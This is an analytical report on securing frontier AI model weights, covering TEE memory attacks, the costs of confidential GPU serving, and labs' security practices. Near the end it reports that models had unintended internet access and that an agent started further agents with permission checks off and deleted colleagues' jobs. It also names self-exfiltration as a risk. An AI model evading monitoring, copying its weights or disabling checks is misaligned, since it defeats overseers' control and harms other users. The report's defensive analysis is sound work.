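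Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor at the Japanese company Acompany, measured about five milliseconds of extra checking on Intel machines. His comparison favours his own scheme, but TEE Anchor and POE work in much the same way. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft from July, describes a signed statement that a given platform belongs to a named owner. The Ritual engineer wrote that Intel had not yet shipped the tools for this, but Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that Intel now supplies them with its attestation software.

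*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposed DCEA just before TEE.fail came out. DCEA is meant to link a confidential virtual machine to its host's TPM, so that an attacker can't combine evidence from two machines.

The Ritual engineer found that Amazon and Microsoft vouched for their machines as part of attestation. Google did not for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on it. Rezabek et al. (2026) describe Microsoft's attestation tokens and Google's certificates for virtual TPMs as partial evidence of where a machine runs. The engineer notes that Amazon's Nitro system, despite its signed attestation, does not protect against an insider with physical access, such as an Amazon technician.

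### Guarded buildings and the people inside them

Every scheme in the table relies on the attacker having no physical access to the listed machines. Large cloud companies work hard to prevent such access. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A thief can buy a server and attach a device to it, but would have to get past these controls to do the same to one of Google's.

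Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, as a technician who works there might. If a technician extracts the attestation key from a listed server, a thief elsewhere can impersonate that server until someone removes it from the list. The owner can remove it faster than the chip maker can, but first has to know about the theft.

The schemes also do not help a developer that distrusts the data centre's owner. If NVIDIA's customer vouches for its own data centre, the developer learns only that this owner has the machine. The developer would need its own staff or inspectors on site, or servers that destroy their secrets when someone opens them. The SL5 draft would require tamper protection for the accelerator itself.

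Adding sites makes secrets harder to protect, since a developer serving the same model from 20 sites has to trust 20 groups of technicians. The Ritual engineer notes that running a service with several operators strengthens its integrity, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but weakens its confidentiality, because any operator holding the secret can leak it.

Tampering before delivery needs a separate precaution. The owner of an Intel server can factory-reset it to give it a new identity for POE, so reports forged under the old identity fail. TEE Anchor uses a different identifier, and Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers to future work. A reset does not remove an interposer still inside the server, so staff also have to inspect the memory modules.

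### Repairing memory encryption

Replacing deterministic encryption would remove the cause, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't make this change with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor already in use. They expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes.

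The existing partial fixes mainly address altered memory. Intel says that a cryptographic integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Its document on memory protection lists this mode along with checks for duplicate addresses and an indication of ownership (Intel, 2026). TEE.fail affects the same two processor families, and an integrity check cannot detect an attack that observes memory without altering it.

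AMD's current firmware checks at start-up for different addresses that map to the same memory location, and reports the result in its attestation. This check defends against BadRAM, a 2024 attack that needed one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment. Battering RAM evades such a check by creating the duplicate addresses after the server has started.

De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) identify two principled solutions in *BadRAM*. The first is stronger cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. If this required an eight-byte version number for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes for version numbers alone, and the processor would have to protect those numbers from replay too.

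The second is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, where nobody can easily attach a device. That limits how much memory a server can have. Data-centre GPUs already have their memory in the package, which gives the SL5 design an advantage. If weights are decrypted only inside the accelerator, an interposer on the host's memory captures only weights encrypted with the data key.

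### Attacks published in 2026

A list of approved processors is only useful if attackers can't extract attestation keys from the machines on it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports extracting the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors using only software. An intruder who did this on a server on the developer's list could forge reports that carry an approved identifier, and neither guards nor location checks would prevent this. A developer therefore has good reason to leave Milan servers off the list.

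*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026), presented in August, describes a related attack on Arm processors. Like BadRAM, the attack makes two addresses lead to the same memory, but it works from an ordinary program without kernel access. It compromised both Linux and TrustZone, the isolation that *TZ-LLM* uses to protect models on phones.

Sakurai also discusses two recent attacks on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. In the first, an attacker redirects a connection to a second enclave that runs identical software on another machine, which may be a server the attacker can open. The second enclave passes every check, but also checking the processor's identifier would expose a switch to an unlisted machine. In the second attack, an attacker reuses details from a genuine connection to read traffic between the two sides. Sakurai argues that a well-designed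 protocol fails only if a private key leaks, so its security again depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

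## What confidential GPU serving costs and where it stops scaling

Confidential mode stops an intruder on the host from reading the weights through the driver, although enclaves are weak against someone who can open the server. A laboratory needs a good reason to leave confidential mode off. Lost throughput (tokens generated per second) is a plausible one, with published estimates of the loss ranging from under 1% to about half.

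Most of that spread comes from software. When a model fits in one server and engineers have tuned the software for confidential mode, the performance loss is usually below 10%, which is a weak reason to leave the weights exposed. Performance loss is a stronger objection for models that run across several servers.

### Where the overhead comes from

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that 96,000 chained matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, took 7.04 seconds with confidential mode on and 7.03 with it off. The weights were already in unencrypted GPU memory, so the GPU had nothing to decrypt.

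Confidential GPU serving slows data transfers between the processor and the GPU. On the B300, encryption cut the transfer rate from processor to GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, so extra threads didn't help. Yin and Wang raised the rate to 34 gigabytes a second by running several separate processes.

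Waiting often slows serving more than the transfer itself does. After each step of text generation, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally the CPU starts this copy and prepares the next step while it runs. In confidential mode, the CPU may have to wait for the copy to finish before preparing the next step, which leaves the GPU idle.

The processor also has to launch each small program that the GPU runs. On a B200, a launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. If a step normally takes time T and includes n launches that each take an extra time c, it now takes

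T + nc

In one test, the inference server vLLM made about 185 launches per step. At 12 microseconds each, they added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, and throughput fell by a third. The usual remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the processor starts with one command. In a synthetic test, recording a whole step this way cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

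The studies disagree about which of these costs matters most. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of one slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each 44 times slower than normal, and ruled out launches as the cause. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says launches are often the larger factor in inference. The tests used different models and software, so both could be right. Either way, engineers should make the processor and GPU communicate less often and keep the processor from waiting.

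Confidential mode also slows communication between GPUs when a model spans several of them. On four B200s, it reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11–18% and raised the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Most of the added delay probably comes from setting up each exchange, although the Blackwell benchmark attributes the slowdown to encryption. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured almost the same extra delay on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the NVLink switches from adding up the GPUs' partial results, because the switches are outside the trusted base, so the GPUs have to do that work themselves.

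### Large batches and the attention cache

The extra time per step is roughly fixed, so it matters less when a step does more work. Adding 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step cuts throughput by a third, but adding it to a 22-millisecond step cuts throughput by only about 9%. Larger batches, longer prompts and larger models all lengthen the step. Verma and Drean ran the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. The delay between tokens rose by 118% when the server handled one short request at a time, and by 49% when it handled 32 longer ones.

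Moving the attention cache, by contrast, involves a lot of data and little arithmetic. The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so they don't have to be recomputed for every new token. A server short of GPU memory can move parts of the cache to host memory and fetch them back later, while the user waits.

In Yin and Wang's test, where each request fetched about 1.1 gigabytes of cache, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. They cut the wait to 413 milliseconds by changing how vLLM scheduled its transfers. On a smaller Blackwell card, they also cut the wait from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds by saving only the parts of the cache that the server had used at least twice.

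### Three studies of lost throughput

*Confidential LLM Inference* is the most independent of the three. Its researchers work at ETH Zurich and don't sell the technology, although Intel supplied hardware and comments. They rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud and ran Llama2 7B, a small model, on vLLM without tuning the GPU software. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 7.5% at worst and 4.4% at best, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew.

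The same study ran models entirely on Intel processors. TDX reduced performance by 5.5–10.7% on one processor, but leaving one memory setting on raised the loss from about 5% to 42%. For small batches, the processor produced tokens more cheaply than the confidential GPU. That won't help a frontier developer, because a 70-billion-parameter model already needed two processors and missed the study's target of 200 milliseconds per token.

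Yin and Wang of Phala, which sells confidential model hosting, ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second, a loss of 21%. vLLM's overlapping scheduler is designed to run transfers in parallel, but confidential mode forces them into a queue. Turning the scheduler off brought throughput up to 4,104 tokens a second, which cut the loss to 9%. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, lost 25% with the scheduler on and 19% with it off.

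The paper reports remaining losses of only about 1% and 5% because it compares the tuned server with an ordinary one that also runs without the overlapping scheduler. A developer deciding whether to turn on confidential mode would compare it with the fastest ordinary server, so 9% and 19% are the fairer figures.

Yin and Wang also wrote a patch that moves the blocking copy to a separate thread. With 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without confidential mode. That closes about half the gap and brings the server to 92% of normal speed, although Yin and Wang claim that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap. Most of the B300 results are single runs on borrowed hardware that the researchers have since returned.

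The Blackwell benchmark comes from staff at Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest, though the paper describes no product. On one B200, an unpatched version of the inference server SGLang lost 34–39% with Qwen3-8B. The patched version lost under 1% with Qwen2.5-72B at most settings and 6.5% at worst. The second model is much larger and would have lost less anyway. But the paper reports that the main patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal speed, so much of the improvement probably came from the patches.

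The same study ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. The tuned server lost about 3% with answers of 2,048 tokens, but 14% with answers of 256. Reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs, and the overhead from that traffic is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Using four GPUs halved the loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

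| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss before tuning | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% | Not tested |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 21% | 9% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-35B, mixture of experts | 25% | 19% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One B200 | Qwen3-8B before, Qwen2.5-72B after | 34–39% | Mostly under 1% |
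| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Not reported | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | Not reported | 1.0–7.5% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement is only a difference in units. A 118% longer delay between tokens is nearly the same slowdown as a 50% loss of throughput, though it sounds far worse.

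The relative loss is also larger on faster GPUs, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the encrypted path to the processor stays about as slow as before. In the same test, the loss was 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300. The low H100 figures are therefore a poor guide to newer hardware running the same software. Even for Hopper, Phala's *Confidential LLMs* advertises an overhead below 5% on the H100 and H200, but Phala's own staff measured about 10% on an H200.

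Software explains most of the rest. Verma and Drean found performance losses of around 1% with an inference server that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, against 30% or more for unmodified vLLM. They work for Tinfoil, which sells inference in enclaves and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses. NVIDIA has an incentive to understate them, and its headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the favourable end of its own results, which average about 96%.

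None of the Blackwell figures comes from an independent lab, but three companies and the chip maker agree that unmodified software loses a lot of performance and that tuning recovers much of it. A frontier lab can pay engineers to do that tuning.

To serve the same traffic as 10,000 ordinary GPUs, a lab would need about 310 extra GPUs at a 3% throughput loss, 990 at 9% and 5,400 at 35%. The cost of the extra GPUs at 3% or 9% is noticeable but small compared with the value of the weights. A 35% loss would be a serious objection when chips are scarce, but it mostly reflects software that nobody has adapted to confidential mode. NVIDIA reports that Apple is using confidential mode to expand its Private Cloud Compute service on Google's cloud, which suggests at least one very large operator finds the cost acceptable.

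A laboratory's own techniques could increase the overhead of confidential serving. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together, speeds up generation but adds communication with the processor. In Verma and Drean's tests, it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Whole Hopper machines and Blackwell partitions

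A customer who wants confidential Hopper GPUs with working NVLink has to take the whole machine. Hopper doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs, so NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and their switches to one tenant. This wastes hardware for anyone whose model needs only two or three GPUs, though it isn't a problem for a laboratory that already fills whole machines.

Blackwell's encrypted links let tenants share a machine. Yin and Wang found that their B300 server assigns GPUs only in fixed partitions of 1, 2, 4 or 8, so a model that needs five GPUs takes eight. They ran two confidential tenants side by side, each with two GPUs, and neither could see the other's. Inside a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes a second, about 45 times the rate from CPU to GPU.

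They confirmed that four-GPU tenants started correctly but didn't run a workload on them, and a software fault prevented them from testing eight-GPU tenants. The other Blackwell studies ran models on eight GPUs, but the Blackwell benchmark found that the extra time per launch rose from 12 to about 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU partition.

Eight B300s hold about 2.3 terabytes, so a one-terabyte model fits comfortably in one confidential partition. A two-terabyte model leaves only about 0.3 terabytes for attention caches and everything else, and a model not much larger than that needs a second machine.

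### The unattested Fabric Manager

Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the partitions by programming the NVLink switches. The tenant can attest its virtual machine and its GPUs, and can read the links' reported health. Yin and Wang found that the tenant can't attest Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routing tables it writes into the switches. The tenant has to trust the host for these, even though confidential mode is supposed to remove the host from the trusted base.

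Yin and Wang describe a gap in the evidence but don't demonstrate an attack. A compromised host could presumably disrupt the links or misroute traffic. On Blackwell, misrouted traffic should reach its recipient only as ciphertext, provided each GPU had agreed keys with the right partners. Stealing weights this way therefore looks much harder than causing an outage. On Hopper, where the links carry plaintext, control of the switches would matter more.

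A tenant with a single GPU and no NVLink avoids the problem, but a frontier model won't fit on one GPU. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and having it sign the routing tables. Until providers do this, a developer who rents part of a shared Blackwell machine should count the provider's Fabric Manager as part of the trusted computing base.

### Models spread over several machines

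GPUs in different machines normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly, a method called RDMA. The Blackwell benchmark reports that confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its machine's CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the other GPU, with encryption along the way. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally.

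This slows any service that processes prompts on one group of machines and generates answers on another, because the attention cache has to move between them. Sending the 1.1-gigabyte cache from Yin and Wang's test would take about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.03. None of the three studies measured such a service in confidential mode. For a laboratory that depends on this kind of serving system, performance is a legitimate reason to delay adopting confidential mode.

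NVIDIA says its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain at close to normal speed, compared with Blackwell's limit of eight GPUs, but it gives no measurements. CoreWeave, a cloud company, plans to offer confidential mode on a smaller eight-GPU Rubin system, starting with selected customers' dedicated machines. Yin and Wang's paper and the Blackwell benchmark both report that TDISP, the standard for direct encrypted connections to devices, should remove much of the overhead of communicating with the CPU, but neither study could test it.

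### Debugging, restarts and key release

Confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and makes the GPU's usual timers unreliable, because precise timings could leak secrets. Software that uses those timers to choose the fastest version of an operation may then pick a slower one. In the Blackwell tests, earlier jobs could also leave a GPU in a faulty state. One early test showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that normally loses 2%, and a reboot cleared the fault. A laboratory can profile its software on test machines with confidential mode off, but that won't reveal problems that confidential mode causes.

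Restarts can be much slower if nobody adapts the loading software. GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gibibyte model, took 287 seconds to load onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang wrote. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both times are for confidential mode, so the difference mainly reflects how poor the default loader is. If eight GPUs can all load at 11 gigabytes a second each, loading a one-terabyte model would take about 11 seconds, compared with just over two without confidential mode. Setting up a partition adds another 10 to 20 seconds.

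Attestation happens once per start, so it doesn't slow individual requests, but every restart depends on the key service. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes OPAQUE's standard for releasing keys after attestation, which the company tried on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The standard's public test suite uses made-up evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks, so it doesn't show how a key service would perform with a large fleet.

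The key service should be able to handle the volume of reports. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU machines has 1,250 hosts, so if each processor and each GPU sent one report, there would be 11,250 to check. The service would have to check about 38 a second to bring every machine back within five minutes of a power failure. Keeping the service available is harder. If it fails, or can't reach the chip maker's list of revoked certificates, running machines continue but none can restart. Operators therefore need several copies of the service in different places, and each copy gives attackers another possible target.

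## What the laboratories have in place and against whom it holds

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Reuters said in a summary carried by the Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

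Both companies did reply elsewhere. Protothema, a Greek news site, reports that Anthropic said advanced state-backed threats required more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies as reported.

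Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Newmoney's *Financial Times* identifies her as research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and notes that the rating concerns how well the defences would resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

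None of these accounts names the assessors or explains how they tested the companies. The evidence for the rating is therefore a press report based on unnamed sources and the agreement of one named expert.

### What SL3 asks for

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 security controls for reaching SL3. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a developer can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. A laboratory that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027, so a small shortfall in December 2026 is unsurprising.

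RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. For stored weights and keys, the catalogue covers encryption at rest, key management and dual authorization. For hosts, it covers lists of the programs a machine may run and limits on each account's privileges. Most large companies with sensitive data already use some version of these controls.

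RAND (2024) had already urged the laboratories to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which weights could leak. It also recommended attack exercises run by outside teams, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing. It said then that none of these measures was widespread and that all were feasible within a year. If the Financial Times is right, two of the richest laboratories had still not fully reached SL3 two and a half years later.

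SL3 also sets a modest standard for protection against a compromised host. RAND's 2024 scale doesn't require confidential computing until SL4, so a laboratory could fully meet SL3 while an intruder in the kernel of a serving machine could still read the weights.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic has described its practice in the most detail. Its August 2026 risk report, summarised by rud.is, lists ten controls on model weights. The table groups these controls by what they mainly stop. The last column is inferred from how such controls normally work, since Anthropic doesn't grade them this way.

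| Control | Mainly stops | Value once an intruder has a serving host's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Fast copying | High, if the limit sits outside the host |
| Network segmentation | Movement between systems | Moderate, if the barrier sits outside the host |
| Centralized monitoring with anomaly detection | Unnoticed theft | Moderate, because the host can falsify its own records |
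| Binary allowlisting (only approved programs run) | Unapproved software | Low, because the kernel can switch it off |
| Two-party approval for weight access | A lone employee or stolen account | Low, because the host already has access |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Copies in unapproved places | Low |
| Hardware security keys, device authorization, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and network source policies | Stolen logins | Low |

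Most of the listed measures protect the accounts and devices that give access to the weights. This is a sensible place to start, given what an attacker could do with a stolen administrator account.

Some of the controls are much more useful together. A thief who stole a privileged session lasting one hour could copy 4.5 terabytes at ten gigabits a second, so hourly re-authentication alone would not protect a one-terabyte model. With an egress limit of one megabit a second, the same thief could copy only 450 megabytes, less than a two-thousandth of the model. Anthropic's actual limit is not public.

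The ten controls include neither enclaves nor the release of keys after attestation. Anthropic wrote about both in 2025, but it was still building the loader it described, and its white paper with Pattern Labs presented a general design. These publications show what the company thinks a good system looks like and don't establish that Claude's weights run inside enclaves today.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking the list. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't identify which six. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but did not. The list is therefore the company's own statement, although the admissions that come with it make it more believable than a simple assurance. The report covers events up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible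 Scaling Policy v3* says that these safeguards have been active since May 2025 and that the company has worked to improve them since.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The most specific account of OpenAI's protections comes from company sources who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the FT report, OpenAI keeps much of its technology on isolated systems with no internet connection. To protect the weights, it applies a "deny by default" rule, under which nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. It also introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and restricted who could learn about new projects. Staff on the o1 model, for example, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

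A deny-by-default rule controls where data can go but does not cap how much can leave. It would stop malware on a host from sending the weights straight to an unknown server. But a public service needs at least one approved route for its answers, and a thief could try to send data out that way, including a 32-byte data key, which would fit easily.

OpenAI's proposals go further than its practice as described above. In 2024 it called for accelerators that can prove their identity and for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the chip. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper similarly proposes encryption in use to protect against attackers already inside the servers. These are research directions and don't show how either company serves its current models.

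Meta runs enclaves at scale in Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits audited. The audit is good evidence about a working enclave system, but Meta built the service to keep users' messages private, including from Meta itself, so it is poor evidence about how Meta protects weights. Meta also released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so encrypting them would serve no purpose.

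| Company | Measure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten controls, including egress limits and two-party approval | In use | Company statement with redactions |
| Anthropic | Small loader that decrypts weights in a separate virtual machine | Under construction in June 2025 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Isolated systems and deny-by-default internet access | In use in 2025 | Press report on unnamed sources |
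| OpenAI | Accelerators that attest themselves | Proposal | Company statement |
| Google | Encryption in use for model weights | Research direction | Company statement |
| Meta | Enclaves for WhatsApp messages | In use, for a different purpose | Company statement and outside audit |

This evidence is thin on key handling, which matters most to an intruder on a serving host. It doesn't show which of these companies keep their wrapping keys in HSMs, or whether a serving machine has to attest its software before it receives a data key. All four probably encrypt their stored weights, but this is an inference from how common the practice is.

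### Insiders, states and the company's own agents

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to hold against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The August report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. It says no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop them yet.

This admission lends some support to the Financial Times report. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company that excludes its most trusted insiders from the threats it defends against falls short of SL3 by its own description. The rating of Anthropic therefore has better support than the rating of OpenAI, where the public evidence comes from the two unnamed sources and Rosen.

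In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the early 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as requiring protection against insiders, and recommending that the whole industry extend this protection to cover even the chief executive and reach RAND's SL4. The August report suggests that Anthropic had not reached the level its policy aimed for six months later.

It also gives reasons to expect the problem to grow. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and its models improve faster than its defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder to obtain a model's abilities in other ways, such as by training an imitation on its answers.

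The intruder could also be an AI agent that the company runs itself. Anthropic's report lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out, as one of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The company argues that it would probably catch such an attempt and limit the harm. Zvi is not convinced that this will hold for future models. He points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

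In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's usage nor the agents. According to rud.is, staff found out because one agent deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such clusters. Nothing suggests that weights left the company, but the case does weaken one item on Anthropic's list, centralized monitoring, which can only detect activity that reaches the monitor.

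### The dispute over cloud insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka argued that this put the company in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets its safeguards. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at a cloud provider could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and Habryka thought the team could then extract the weights.

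Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that cloud deployments received the same ASL-3 protections as any other, with no exceptions. Habryka asked whether that meant no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the concern was addressed by a policy change of 14 May 2025, which had put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. The term covers those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

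The argument then depended on who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thought the word naturally included people with authorized access at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights.

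Habryka answered that the policy refers to access to the *systems* and does not mention authorization. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorized access and did not know why the policy was worded that way. Under his reading, a data-centre technician who can open a server but has no permission to read the weights is an ordinary attacker whom the standard must stop. Karnofsky accepted that such people were in scope. He thought Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

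Karnofsky doubted that executives would support such a theft, and said his main concern at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Another critic, Max Hodak, told Habryka that it would be a felony and would do Microsoft far more harm than good. Habryka also thought it unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But he objected that Anthropic had promised to resist a class of attacker, whether or not those attackers were motivated.

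Habryka has the better case on the wording, at least for the 2025 policy, and the evidence on the technology also tends to support him. Amazon's Nitro is meant to keep operators out, but TEE.fail had shown in late October how much a cheap device on the memory connection can reveal. Anthropic's loader design also left the cloud provider in charge of the hypervisor and the building. However, nobody has shown that a team could use such a device unnoticed in a guarded data centre and leave with a frontier model. Protection against a cloud provider's leadership probably depends less on encryption than on contracts, criminal law and the number of people who would have to keep quiet.

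### Known thefts and attempts

Public cases of stolen weights are rare. RAND counted one or two permanent leaks by 2024, and in autumn 2026 Alper still reported in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few were known. Chinese companies have more often used distillation, training their own models on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many such cases.

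The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded, in a joint report in November, that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Enclaves and HSMs don't prevent this kind of extraction, because it uses answers that the developer deliberately sends out. The report has a classified annex, so its public findings may be incomplete.

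In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained an Anthropic API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks, but Anthropic says nobody reached weights, customer data or its core networks. An outside tip alerted the company, which then contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

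In nine letters announced on 30 April (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), members of Congress asked companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft how they detect Chinese espionage and manage insiders. They also asked whether each company could prevent the theft of its models and whether it has a policy of telling the government about threats.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights, and what defences they have. He warned that one theft could erase the American lead in AI. The companies did not immediately comment to Alper. They do not have to answer such letters. A company that had detected a serious attempt would also have commercial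 and security reasons to keep it quiet.

The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that the defences work, because a state that copied a model's weights could run them privately for years. The developer would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft.

### Ordinary controls or new hardware

RAND's SL3 report and the SL5 draft both adapt the same federal catalogue of controls. The SL3 report has 262 controls that a company can put in place within a year, while the current web version of the SL5 draft has only 43, chosen because they involve buildings, chips and staff that take years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as putting "what has to start now" first.

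The ordinary controls are worth finishing because better accelerators would not block the routes intruders use to get in. The contractors in April used a flaw in a data platform, and others could exploit a bug in an inference server or take over an administrator's account. A laboratory that waited for the accelerators in the SL5 draft would also leave its current models exposed in the meantime.

Those who want to start on hardware now reply that a determined state could still steal the weights even if all ordinary controls were in place. They add that new chips take so long to develop that delay now would mean no protection at the end of the decade. RAND made a similar argument in 2024, saying that rapid progress in AI would require investment "starting today". Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He justifies it partly on the grounds that it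 would give the United States the option of protecting models against the most capable states if that became strategically important.

These two programmes need mostly different resources. Writing requirements for a future chip takes a small team and some bargaining power with suppliers, while SL3 depends mostly on the daily work of operations staff. A large laboratory can do both. A smaller one should finish the ordinary controls first, because chip makers are unlikely to redesign a product for it.

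The harder conflict is between security and research speed. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting what employees can see. The Free Press Journal notes that this could slow the development of new models. A company that takes these measures alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concluded that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more".

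*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of bringing that about. It rates self-regulation lowest for security, because each company decides how much protection is worth paying for. It rates mandatory government standards highest for security, but also most burdensome for industry. That option includes inspections and independent penetration tests by the government. Such a test could establish whether an intruder on a serving host can read the weights, without the laboratory having to publish the details Anthropic redacted.
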